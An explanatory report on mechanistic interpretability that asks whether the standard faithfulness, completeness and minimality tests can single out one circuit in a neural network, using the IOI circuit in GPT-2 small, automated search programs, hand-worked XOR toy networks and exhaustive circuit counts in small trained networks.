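# Do the tests for a neural network circuit single out one subnetwork?

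## What a circuit is and how one is accepted as an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training, not a programmer, sets the network's weights, so engineers can read every weight and still not know what steps the network takes to complete a sentence. To narrow the problem, researchers usually pick one behaviour and look for the part of the network that produces it, which they call a circuit. The standard test of a proposed circuit is to disable the rest of the network and check whether the behaviour remains.

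A circuit that passes is sufficient for the behaviour. A quite different part of the same network might also be sufficient, and a researcher who stopped after finding one could not tell. Whether another part is sufficient depends on what counts as a part, what "disable" means and how closely the circuit must reproduce the behaviour.

### The network as a graph

One can draw any neural network as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge wherever one component takes another's output as input. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic network of successive layers of artificial neurons, the components are single neurons. Most language models are transformers, whose components are usually larger.

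A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector, a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the rest of the computation in terms of a residual stream. The vector at each token's position is a running total: every component reads the total so far and adds its own output to it. An attention head moves information between positions, for example from a name early in the sentence to the place where the next word is due. An MLP block is a small multilayer perceptron that works on one position at a time. Since components only ever add to the stream, the input to any of them is a sum:

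input to component i = initial token vector + outputs of all components upstream of i

Each term in the sum is an edge, and an experimenter can change a term for one component that reads it while leaving it intact for the others. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov count 32,491 edges in it (*Have Faith in Faithfulness*, 2024), treating each head's three inputs (query, key and value, which determine where the head attends and what it copies) as separate.

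A circuit is a subset of these components and edges that someone proposes as the explanation of one behaviour. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which have 2 to the power of 32,491 subsets. That number has 9,781 digits, far too many subsets to ever test them all. Researchers also choose how to define the graph. Some treat whole layers as nodes, others use single neurons, and others use each head at each token position.

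### Indirect object identification

The most widely used test case for circuits in language models is indirect object identification (IOI), a task built on a single sentence pattern. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small sentences that stop just before a name, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the indirect object's probability averaged 49%.

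### Ablation

A network with holes in it will not run, so something has to fill the place of every missing signal. Ablation is the general word for overwriting a signal in order to disable it. For a circuit made of edges, Hanna and colleagues write the operation as follows:

input to v = Σ [ i(e) · z(u) + (1 − i(e)) · z′(u) ]

The sum runs over all edges e from a component u into v. The switch i(e) is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise, z(u) is the output of u in the current run, and z′(u) is the substitute for that output. When every switch is 1, the formula describes the ordinary network.

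The substitute can be zero (zero ablation), an average over many inputs (mean ablation), the component's value on one other input (resample ablation) or, in some work, random noise. Wang and colleagues used the mean over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This erases which name occurred twice but keeps the information that a name belongs in the gap, so their circuit only had to pick the right name. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note that the alternative input largely defines the task.

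Researchers disagree about whether to set the components outside a circuit to zero. Wang and colleagues regard zero as arbitrary, because later components may depend on the usual average of a signal, and removing that average produced noisy results. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* that averages and resampled values still carry traces of the original information, and that only zero removes it. When they reran circuits from earlier methods with everything outside them set to zero, performance fell to near chance. This test is harder, but a failure is ambiguous because the circuit may have lacked something the behaviour needs or the zeros may have pushed its components into a state that never arises in ordinary use.

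Researchers must also make other choices, such as whether to overwrite a component's output for every component that receives it or only along one edge. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six such choices. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices. They conclude that a circuit's score reflects the method of testing as well as the circuit.

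### Scores for faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output matches the full network's once everything outside the circuit is ablated. The simplest measure is the circuit error, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define for a circuit C and a model M as

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs x on which C(x) = M(x))

An error of zero means the circuit and the model give the same answer every time. The error doesn't reflect how confident either was or anything about their lower-ranked answers. Yu and colleagues prefer plain task accuracy, which compares the circuit's answer with the right one, so the circuit gets credit when it is right and the model is wrong.

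Logit difference adds confidence. A logit is the raw score of a token before the network converts scores into probabilities. For IOI the measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Wang and colleagues average this over many prompts, call the average F, and report the gap |F(M) − F(C)|. Mueller and colleagues use a ratio:

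f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference and ∅ is the network with everything ablated, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means the full model's preference. Neither version includes the logits of the other tokens in the vocabulary. Averaging also hides errors that cancel, as when a circuit overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots on the rest.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole probability distributions:

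KL(M ‖ C) = Σ M(y) · log( M(y) / C(y) )

The sum runs over every token y, and M(y) and C(y) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give it. The result is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found this measure the least flawed of those they tried. However, it treats mismatches on words unrelated to the task like any others. Yu and colleagues object to this because a circuit for one task need not reproduce the rest of the model.

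The choice of score can decide whether a circuit passes. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 50%, "John" 2% and all other words together 48%. One circuit reproduces these figures. Another gives "Mary" 5%, "John" 0.2% and the other words 94.8%, divided among them in the same proportions as in the full model. Both circuits make "Mary" 25 times as likely as "John", so their logit differences are equal and both get a perfect score on a test that compares only the two names. However, the KL divergence from the full model is 0 for the first circuit and about 0.87 for the second.

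A further ambiguity comes from components that work against the right answer, which GPT-2 small contains. Leaving them out can raise f above 1. Mueller and colleagues think researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals, so they split it into two scores. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of f as the circuit grows from nothing to the whole network, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, and zero is best. A later competition used both scores, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the distance when the aim is to explain the model's full algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. The distance is also the relevant score for whether an explanation is unique. But like every score above, it compares only outputs and doesn't measure whether the circuit reaches its output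 by the steps the full network takes.

### The three criteria of 2022

Wang and colleagues knew that matching the model's outputs was not enough, and the tests they proposed with their IOI circuit are stricter than most later ones. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate token heads detect the repeated "John", S-inhibition heads direct later attention away from it, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. The other four classes assist, duplicate or oppose these three.

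The first criterion was faithfulness. The circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56, so it recovered 87%.

Completeness requires that the circuit contain everything the behaviour uses. Wang and colleagues had found heads that take over only when others are knocked out, and they wanted a test that such heads could not slip through. Their test compares the circuit and the full model under the same damage. For every subset K of the circuit, the quantity

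|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K is the circuit without K and M∖K is the full model without K. Imagine a model with two separate pathways, each able to do the job alone. A circuit consisting of one pathway is perfectly faithful. Now let K be that whole pathway. Nothing is left of the circuit, the model carries on with the other pathway, and the gap is large.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample of them. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for the worst subset found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's entire logit difference. The circuit, which is the best known in the field, therefore failed their hardest test, as they acknowledged. They also tested a cruder circuit that left out the heads that oppose the answer or take over when others are removed. Its faithfulness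 gap was 0.1, smaller than the fuller circuit's 0.46. Choosing by faithfulness alone would therefore have favored the cruder circuit, which was the worse explanation because random and class-wise removals easily showed it to be incomplete.

Minimality requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary components. For each component v, there must be some subset K of the rest of the circuit such that removing v along with K changes the result substantially compared with removing K alone, so that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Using K allows redundant components to pass the test, since removing one may have little effect until its substitutes are also removed. Every component of the IOI circuit passed, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the original logit difference. Other papers use stronger or weaker versions of minimality.

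Later work mostly replaced the completeness test with one that takes less computation. Yu and colleagues consider random sampling of subsets unreliable, and instead measure how well the complement, everything outside the circuit, performs the task, which it should do badly. In the notation above, this is roughly the case K = C, where removing K leaves the circuit empty, and the model without the circuit should do no better than an empty one. Plain faithfulness is the case where K is empty. Checking only these two cases can miss redundancy that shows up when K contains some but not all of the circuit.

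Suppose a behaviour needs component a and either b or c. The circuit {a, b} is faithful and its complement {c} fails, so it passes both low-compute tests. So does {a, c}, which means the weaker test leaves two acceptable circuits of equal size. The original test rejects both. For example, removing b stops {a, b} from working, while the full model continues through a and c. Only {a, b, c} passes the original test.

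### How programs search for circuits

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it tests the incoming edges one at a time, replacing the signal with its value on a corrupted input, and deletes the edge if the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a chosen threshold. On a task about completing a span of years, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had identified. The procedure is greedy, so the result depends on the order in which it tests edges. In a toy transformer where either of two heads was enough, ACDC deleted the edge from the head it tested first and then had to keep the edge from the second. With the order reversed, it would have kept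 the first head's edge and deleted the second's.

Edge attribution patching, from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoids testing edges one by one. It estimates the effect of each from the slope of the task measure:

score = (corrupted signal − clean signal) · (gradient of the measure with respect to the signal)

The method scores all edges with two forward passes and one backward pass, then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. These scores only roughly estimate the effects of ablation. On a task about Python documentation, they correlated weakly with the measured effects (R² = 0.27), but across tasks the method recovered hand-found circuits better overall than ACDC. It cannot use KL divergence, because the intact network's divergence from itself is zero, and the gradient at that minimum is also zero. Hanna and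 colleagues solved this by averaging gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean input. Plain attribution scores each edge with all the others in place, so two edges that can substitute for each other may both score near zero.

Learned masks choose edges by optimisation. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gives every edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend of its clean and corrupted signals. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together, keeping the KL divergence low while pushing towards a target sparsity, and a final cut-off, such as 0.5, decides which edges are in the circuit. The model's own weights stay fixed. DiscoGP, a program by Yu and colleagues, blends the clean signal with zero instead of a corrupted signal and adds a penalty when the complement can still do the task. Both programs use random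 numbers during training, so repeated runs can differ.

Each run of any of these programs returns one circuit, without counting the others that would have scored as well. Bhaskar and colleagues report that on a varied version of IOI their circuits had 2.65 times fewer edges than those of the next-best method at equal faithfulness. This is an advance in searching, as they say, but it also means that at least two circuits had passed at the same level and the smaller was preferred. Other studies judged a search by its overlap with a hand-made circuit, which assumes that the hand-made one is correct. Hanna and colleagues showed the weakness of this measure when they found two methods that both overlapped heavily with the reference components, although one produced less faithful circuits.

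### Identifiability and rival explanations

Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely, given the modelling assumptions. The model y = (a + b)x is not identifiable, because data that fit a = 1 and b = 3 fit a = 2 and b = 2 equally well, no matter how much is collected. Méloux and colleagues applied the term to interpretability, citing Rothenberg (1971). They call an explanation identifiable when exactly one candidate satisfies the stated criteria. Identifiability depends on the criteria and the network, so a search that returns the same circuit every time does not establish it. The search may be picking the same one of many circuits that satisfy the criteria. All the circuits that the criteria do not distinguish form an equivalence class.

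Different explanations of a network can be compatible. An account of GPT-2 small in terms of attention heads and one in terms of neurons can both be right, because they describe the network at different levels of detail. Two circuits for different behaviours do not conflict either. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible only if they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but differ in the algorithm they propose or in where in the network they place it.

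The part of the definition about location is open to dispute. It makes two circuits with different edges rivals even if they carry out the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) look for a difference in what the circuits compute, because they do not accept a difference in edges as sufficient evidence of a different mechanism. They run each circuit on the other's inputs and swap internal states between inputs (interchange interventions). Someone who wants to remove a behaviour by cutting edges needs to know where the circuit is, so two locations are two different answers. Someone who wants to predict what the model will do on a new sentence may be content with either circuit.

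## Two networks small enough to work by hand

Two toy networks from recent papers each contain several different circuits that match the full network perfectly. One network has two internal nodes and the other has six. Their arithmetic is exact, and a reader can check every subset on paper, so a loose threshold or a poor search can't explain the result. In a trained network, either one could always be the explanation when two candidates pass the same test, because nobody knows the right circuit in advance.

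### Two pathways, either of which is enough

The smaller example comes from an appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain-scanning study in which a dead fish appeared to react to photographs. The input X is either 0 or 1, and it is 1 with probability p. Two internal nodes copy it, and the output combines them:

A = X, B = X, Y = A OR B

Y is 1 if at least one of A and B is 1, so Y always equals X. The candidate circuits are the four subsets of the internal nodes: the empty set, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. To test a candidate, we set every internal node outside it to zero.

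With B set to zero, Y = A OR 0 = A = X, so {A} gives the right output for both inputs. So does {B}, and so does {A, B}, which ablates nothing. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong when X is 1. Three of the four candidates therefore tie with zero error. This is an example of overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient for the same output.

Preferring smaller circuits eliminates {A, B} and leaves {A} and {B}. No other simplicity criterion can separate these two, because swapping the labels A and B gives the same network, so any criterion that treats the labels alike must score both circuits equally. When matching outputs is the only evidence, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole equivalence class, which here means reporting that either pathway is sufficient.

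The tie breaks if the experimenter sets a node by hand and asks each circuit to predict the output. A circuit that contains the node responds to the change. A circuit without it predicts no change, since the node is already disabled. Working through the possibilities gives these outputs:

| Experimenter sets | Full network and {A, B} | {A} | {B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | X | X | X |
| A to 0 | X | 0 | X |
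| A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X |
| B to 0 | X | X | 0 |
| B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 |

{A} makes wrong predictions in two rows. When A is forced to 0, the network still outputs X through B, but {A} doesn't include B and predicts 0, which is wrong if X is 1. When B is forced to 1, the network outputs 1 for either input, but {A} predicts X, which is wrong if X is 0. {B} fails in the same two rows with A and B swapped, and only {A, B} is right in every row. Setting A to 1 amounts to an interchange intervention, because A is 1 when the input is 1.

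{A} and {B} also fail the completeness test of 2022, which removes the same parts from the circuit and from the full network and compares the results. Let F be the share of inputs on which the output is correct. Removing A from {A} leaves the empty circuit, with F = 1 − p. Removing A from the full network leaves B, with F = 1. The gap is p, which is one half if both inputs are equally common.

{A, B} passes because it is the full network. It also passes the minimality test of Wang and colleagues, which allows for redundant parts, even though a circuit half its size also works.

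The interventions in this example single out the entire network. A full network predicts its own response to any intervention without error, so it remains a perfect candidate however many interventions the experimenter adds. If only one perfect candidate remains, it must therefore be the full network. To single out anything smaller, the experimenter must also prefer smaller candidates, so as to drop the parts that no intervention shows to matter. Choosing interventions is easy in this example because its designer knows where the pathways are. It is harder in a larger network, where a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as an open problem.

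### Six nodes and four meanings of "minimal"

"Minimal" already has two meanings above, and Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four. They illustrate them with a network built on XOR (exclusive or, written ⊕). The XOR of several bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, so two equal bits cancel. The network has two input bits, x1 and x2, and six nodes:

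v1 = x2

v2 = v3 = x1

v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2

v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The output is the XOR of all six. Since v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and v6 is always 0, the network outputs x2. A subset of the nodes counts as faithful if it outputs x2 on all four possible inputs while the other nodes are set to zero.

Hadad and colleagues give an example of each kind of minimality but no totals. The counts in the following table come from working through all 64 subsets by hand for this report.

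| Grade | Requirement | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Matches the network on every input | 16 |
| Quasi-minimal | Faithful, and removing some one component breaks it | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Faithful, and removing any one component breaks it | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Faithful, and no smaller faithful circuit lies inside it | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | Faithful, and no faithful circuit anywhere has fewer components | 1 |

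The 16 subsets are those in which x1 cancels out of the total and x2 remains. Leaving v6 aside, four of them include v1, both or neither of v2 and v3, and both or neither of v4 and v5. Four more leave out v1 and include exactly one of v2 and v3 and exactly one of v4 and v5. Adding v6 to any of these eight changes nothing, so the count doubles to 16.

Quasi-minimality excludes none of the 16, because each contains a node it cannot lose. Local minimality excludes the eight that contain v6. Three of the remaining eight, {v1, v2, v3}, {v1, v4, v5} and {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, contain the smaller circuit {v1}, so they are not subset-minimal. That leaves five: {v1}, which is the smallest, and the pairs {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4} and {v3, v5}.

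(Hadad and colleagues present {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as quasi-minimal and nothing stricter. By their own definition it is locally minimal too. Without v2, for instance, it outputs x1 ⊕ x2. A circuit that really is only quasi-minimal is {v1, v6}.)

The five subset-minimal circuits use two algorithms. {v1} reads x2 directly, while each of the four pairs computes x2 as x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2). The pairs differ only in which copy of a node they use. There are therefore five rival explanations if we count by location, but two if we count by algorithm. Choosing {v1} because it is smallest formally singles out one circuit, but v2 to v5 are just as active in the full network as v1 is.

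All 16 faithful circuits in this network pass the completeness test. The full network and each faithful circuit have the same total, x2, and removing a set of nodes K that the circuit contains takes the same bits out of both totals, so the gap is zero for every K. The network has no backups for the test to detect, since removing any one of v1 to v5 ruins the output. The 2022 minimality test then rules out only the circuits that contain v6, which leaves eight circuits that satisfy all three 2022 criteria.

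Niels and Iván give a similar case with three nodes in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*. One node does the task alone, and the other two always output −1 and +1, which cancel. The working node passes all three tests by itself, and so does the full set of three. The minimality test checks nodes one at a time, and removing just one of the cancelling nodes spoils the output, so each appears necessary. Redrawing the graph with the cancelling pair as a single node leaves the computation unchanged, but the larger circuit is then no longer minimal, so the test's result depends on how finely the graph is drawn.

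Setting nodes by hand singles out one circuit in the XOR network, but it is one that subset-minimality rejected as bloated. In this test, the experimenter gives each node in turn the value it has on some other input. Changing any of v1 to v5 this way can flip the network's output, and a circuit without that node misses the flip. Only {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} and the full set of six pass, and preferring the smaller one leaves the five-node circuit. This circuit predicts what happens when someone interferes with the network, while {v1} gives a shorter account of how to get the output, so which is the better explanation depends on what one wants it for.

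### Monotonic criteria

Whether a count such as 16 means anything depends on a property that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. A faithfulness criterion is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit always gives another faithful circuit. The criterion is monotonic on the two-pathway network, since {A} and {B} are both faithful and so is {A, B}.

Under a monotonic criterion, nearly all the circuits in a raw count add no information beyond a smaller faithful circuit they contain. If a circuit with k of a network's n components is faithful, so are all 2^(n − k) circuits that contain it. If the test behind ACDC's 68-edge circuit in GPT-2 small were monotonic, that one result would mean that 2^32,423 circuits pass. If the five subset-minimal circuits of the XOR network had come from a monotonic criterion, 50 of the 64 subsets would be faithful. The informative number is therefore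 the count of subset-minimal circuits. Counting locally minimal circuits gives the same number, because if a circuit contains any smaller faithful circuit, it also contains a faithful one with just one component fewer than itself.

Zero ablation need not be monotonic. In the XOR network {v1} is faithful and {v1, v2} is not, because v2 needs v3 to cancel it. Hadad and colleagues give a second example that uses ordinary artificial neurons. For an input x between 0 and 1, three hidden units each output x, and the output is

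h1 − h2 + h3 = x

Here h3 alone is faithful, but adding h1 makes the output 2x. In both cases, a component may carry a signal that a second component normally removes, so zeroing the second component leaves that signal in place.

A stricter criterion can be monotonic. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit to match the network for every combination of values that the outside components can take within a given range. Adding a component to a circuit that passes only fixes that component at its true value, which the test already covered, so the larger circuit passes too. Ordinary ablation tests try one substitute value, or a sample of them, so they don't guarantee this.

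### What greedy pruning returns

If the criterion is monotonic, a greedy search such as ACDC reaches a subset-minimal circuit in a single pass through the network. The search keeps a component only if removing it would make the circuit fail the criterion, and removing it would still make the circuit fail after other components have been removed.

The order of testing determines which subset-minimal circuit the program reaches. In the two-pathway network it returns whichever node it tests last, just as ACDC did with two interchangeable heads. If the criterion is monotonic, the program can reach any subset-minimal circuit by testing everything outside that circuit first. Each of those removals leaves a set that still contains the circuit, so each succeeds, and then nothing more can be removed. Rerunning a greedy search in different orders is therefore a way to look for rival circuits with little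 compute.

Without monotonicity, greedy pruning can stop while unnecessary units remain. In the network with h1, h2 and h3, removing any single unit changes the output, so greedy pruning keeps all three although one would be enough. Hadad and colleagues extend the example to any number of cancelling pairs. With a hundred pairs, the network has 201 hidden units, and greedy pruning keeps them all.

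The XOR network is more misleading because every rerun of a greedy search gives the same circuit, although seven other locally minimal circuits exist, five of them smaller by at least three nodes. Removing any one of v1 to v5 from the full network breaks it, so the search deletes v6 and stops at {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, whatever order it tries the nodes in.

### Blocking sets

Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a set of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit, which shifts the question from which components are enough to which cannot all be removed. Under a monotonic criterion, blocking sets are easy to test for, because a set is blocking exactly when the full network fails the criterion without it.

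Every faithful circuit must share at least one component with every blocking set, because otherwise it would survive the set's removal. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Hadad and colleagues prove a duality under a monotonic criterion: the smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets is a smallest faithful circuit, and the smallest hitting set of all the faithful circuits is a smallest blocking set. In the two-pathway network, the only blocking set is {A, B}, so the smallest circuits are {A} and {B}, each of which hits it. The faithful circuits are {A}, {B} and {A, B}, and only {A, B} hits all three, so it is the smallest blocking set. For a behaviour that needs a and either b or c, the blocking sets that contain no smaller blocking set are {a} and {b, c}, so the smallest circuits are {a, b} and {a, c}.

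The duality is useful in practice because even a partial list of blocking sets gives a lower bound on circuit size. Hadad and colleagues tried this on a network of 31 neurons that recognises handwritten digits, listing blocking sets of up to three neurons. In some runs, the size of the circuit found by greedy pruning matched the lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit exists, though there may be others of the same size.

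Blocking sets also give a simple check for uniqueness when the criterion is monotonic. We remove each component from the full network in turn, collect those whose removal breaks it, and test the collection as a circuit. Every faithful circuit must contain all of these components, so if the collection is faithful, it is the only subset-minimal circuit. Otherwise there are at least two. The check takes one test per component, plus one for the collection. In the two-pathway network, no single removal breaks the network, so the collection is empty. The empty circuit fails the test, so there is more than one subset-minimal circuit.

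The same check gives a false result on the XOR network, which is not monotonic. It collects v1 to v5 and, because they are faithful together, returns them as the only answer. Anyone using this shortcut on a language model would first have to show that the ablation test is monotonic.

### How hard it is to find or count circuits

A large network has too many subsets to list, so it matters whether a faster method could find the smallest circuit or count the competing ones. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this question for multilayer perceptrons in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, with single neurons as components. They define a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output in isolation, either on one given input (local) or on all inputs (global).

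They prove that deciding whether a local circuit of at most a given size exists is NP-complete. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The global version belongs to a class thought to be harder still, because checking even one proposed circuit means ruling out a mismatch on every possible input. Both problems remain hard when the network is shallow or the requested circuit is small. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

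Adolfi and colleagues show that counting the sufficient circuits for a single input is also hard. The problem is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Counting only the minimal circuits, those with no smaller sufficient circuit inside them, is more informative because it leaves out circuits with unneeded parts, but it is #P-complete too. Counting over all inputs is no easier.

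They leave open the question of finding one minimal circuit, with no limit on its size, even for a single input. Greedy pruning would settle the question if their criterion were monotonic, but it is not. Deleting neurons can break a working circuit or repair a broken one, as in the XOR network.

Adolfi and colleagues do prove that finding a quasi-minimal circuit for one input is feasible. The search puts the components in a line and removes the first half. If the circuit still works, the search removes more, and if the circuit fails, it puts some back. It halves the interval each time until it finds a circuit that works but would fail without the next component in line, which makes the circuit quasi-minimal. For a graph with as many edges as GPT-2 small, this takes about 15 tests. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that programs such as ACDC give interesting results partly because they are well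 suited to this easier problem. But quasi-minimality is a very weak requirement. All 16 faithful circuits in the XOR network meet it, including the full network with its idle sixth node.

They also looked at redundancy. Checking whether a behaviour survives the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group is intractable in general but manageable when the group is small. A researcher who suspects that a dozen particular neurons can substitute for one another can test every subset of them, since there are only 4,096.

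These hardness results all concern the worst case, so they show that no efficient method works on every network, but a particular trained network may be much easier. Adolfi and colleagues mention that redundancy could help, although they find the experimental evidence so far discouraging. Redundancy would make a circuit easier to find by providing many substitutes, so the circuit found would not be unique. If a network is small enough, a computer can still count its circuits exactly by testing every subset of components. This is feasible for twenty components, which have about a million subsets, while forty have about a trillion.

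## Counting every circuit in a small network trained on XOR

The ties in the toy networks above came from weights chosen by hand. Méloux and colleagues looked for ties in trained networks small enough for a computer to test every circuit. Their main example is a multilayer perceptron trained on XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

The 18 edges in this network have 262,144 subsets. Most of these leave some neuron in the circuit with no incoming connection or no outgoing one. Excluding those, and any that don't use both inputs, leaves 9,625 candidates.

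The search first locates circuits and then interprets them, an order Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what". The reverse strategy starts from a proposed algorithm and looks for a part of the network that fits it. In the first step, the program deletes every neuron and edge outside a candidate circuit, which amounts to zero ablation, and runs what is left on its own. A circuit is perfect if it gives the right XOR answer on all the validation data. The program found 85 perfect circuits, fewer than 1% of the 9,625 connected candidates.

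An output above 0.5 counts as 1, so a circuit that outputs 0.6 where the full network outputs 0.99 still passes. Comparing the raw outputs instead might rule out some of the 85 circuits.

In the second step, the program tries to read each perfect circuit as a set of logic gates, layer by layer. For each neuron, it lists the activations for the different inputs and looks for a gap where it can place a cut. Activations above the cut count as 1 and those below it as 0. The pattern of ones and zeros then matches a gate such as AND or OR. If the activations overlap and leave no gap, the program abandons that reading. If several cuts or gates are possible, it follows each one separately.

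The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, for a total of 45,543. Méloux and colleagues consider this an undercount because the program matches each gate to a single neuron and ignores gates that several neurons might carry out together.

### One circuit with 24 readings

Two readings of one circuit can disagree about which neuron computes the answer. Méloux and colleagues published every reading of one circuit from a second XOR network of the same size. That network had 59 perfect circuits, with 114,230 readings in total. The published circuit is among the 12 sparsest and has 24 readings. It keeps two neurons in the first hidden layer, here called P and Q, and two in the second, here called R and S.

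Each of the four neurons has three levels of activation. P, for example, is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when only one of them is, and highest when neither is. A logic gate has only two values, so a reading has to merge the middle level with one of the others. The choice of cut decides which gate the neuron appears to compute from the network's two inputs:

| Neuron | Gate with the lower cut | Gate with the higher cut |
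|---|---|---|
| P | NAND (not both inputs are 1) | NOR (neither input is 1) |
| Q | NAND | NOR |
| R | XNOR (the inputs are equal) | AND |
| S | NAND | XOR |

In one published reading, P computes NAND, Q computes NOR, and R combines them to determine whether the inputs are equal. The output neuron reverses R's answer and ignores S. In another reading, P and Q do the same, but S computes XOR and the output neuron copies S, ignoring R. Both readings fit every activation the circuit produces when it runs normally. They conflict because they propose different steps and place the finished answer in different neurons.

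An experimenter could test the two readings against each other by overwriting S. This would have no effect if the first reading is right, but the output would follow the new value if the second is right. The circuit-first search doesn't include this test, since it only checks readings against activations from ordinary inputs.

The figure of 24 overstates the disagreement. The list contains only six ways of placing the cuts, and each appears four times with different gate names. For example, when P is NAND and Q is NOR, R appears both as "NOT P" and as "P NOR Q". These gates differ only when P is 0 and Q is 1, which can't happen because P is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and Q is 1 only when both are 0. The two names therefore describe the same behaviour on every input. Three of the six ways of placing the cuts are also copies of the other three with P and Q exchanged. By this count, the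 circuit has three different algorithms, each of which fits in two places.

The total of 45,543 probably includes many such duplicates. A neuron that reads three others could receive eight combinations of ones and zeros, but XOR has only four different inputs, so at least four of the eight never occur. This makes it possible for even more gates to differ only in name. The count of 85 circuits doesn't depend on gate names, so this objection doesn't affect it.

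One could also object that the conflict comes from treating three-level neurons as two-valued gates. Describing P as a quantity that falls as the number of ones rises would require no cutoff. But Méloux and colleagues chose logic gates to hold the type of explanation fixed, and a researcher who wants a short algorithm instead of a list of weights has to make some simplification like this.

### Nested circuits and ties for the sparsest

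A small circuit and a larger one that contains it are counted separately in the total of 85. If adding parts to a circuit that meets the criterion always produced another that meets it, these larger circuits alone could make the total large.

The criterion for the second XOR network was not monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a perfect circuit could make it fail. The circuit with 24 readings uses four of the six hidden neurons and at most ten of the 18 edges. At least 87 larger connected circuits contain it. If all of them had passed, the network would have had at least 88 perfect circuits, but an exhaustive search found 59, so at least 29 of the larger circuits must have failed. The hand-built XOR network behaved in the same way. Because larger circuits can fail like this, the number of perfect circuits that contain no smaller perfect one can't be worked out from the totals of 85 and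 59.

Another group of researchers repeated the experiment on a similarly small XOR network and checked whether the circuits were nested. Several sets of neurons gave perfect accuracy, and in many pairs neither set contained the other, so padding cannot account for those pairs. Each set also worked with several different selections of edges.

The same group considered choosing the circuit with the fewest edges. This could not decide between two of the perfect circuits they found, which had the same neurons and the same number of edges but different wiring. Even when one circuit is the sparsest, a researcher still has to choose among its readings, as with the sparse circuit that had 24.

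### Wider networks and harder tasks

A single network could be atypical, so Méloux and colleagues trained many more, each on a two-input gate such as AND, OR or XOR, with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The 40 edges in a network with five neurons per hidden layer have about a trillion subsets, too many to test. The researchers therefore tested only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components (a sparsity above 0.3).

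This cut-off excludes the larger circuits, including the full network. These tend to have the most readings, because the number of readings grows exponentially with circuit size. The reported totals are therefore lower bounds.

Before running the experiment, Méloux and colleagues saw reasons why a wider network might have more circuits or fewer. It has more places for a circuit to be, but it also has more capacity than the task requires, so training might leave most of it inactive, with only a small part that could serve as an explanation. In the experiment, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 at width 2 to 910,000 at width 5. These medians leave out networks in which the program found no reading, and no network had exactly one.

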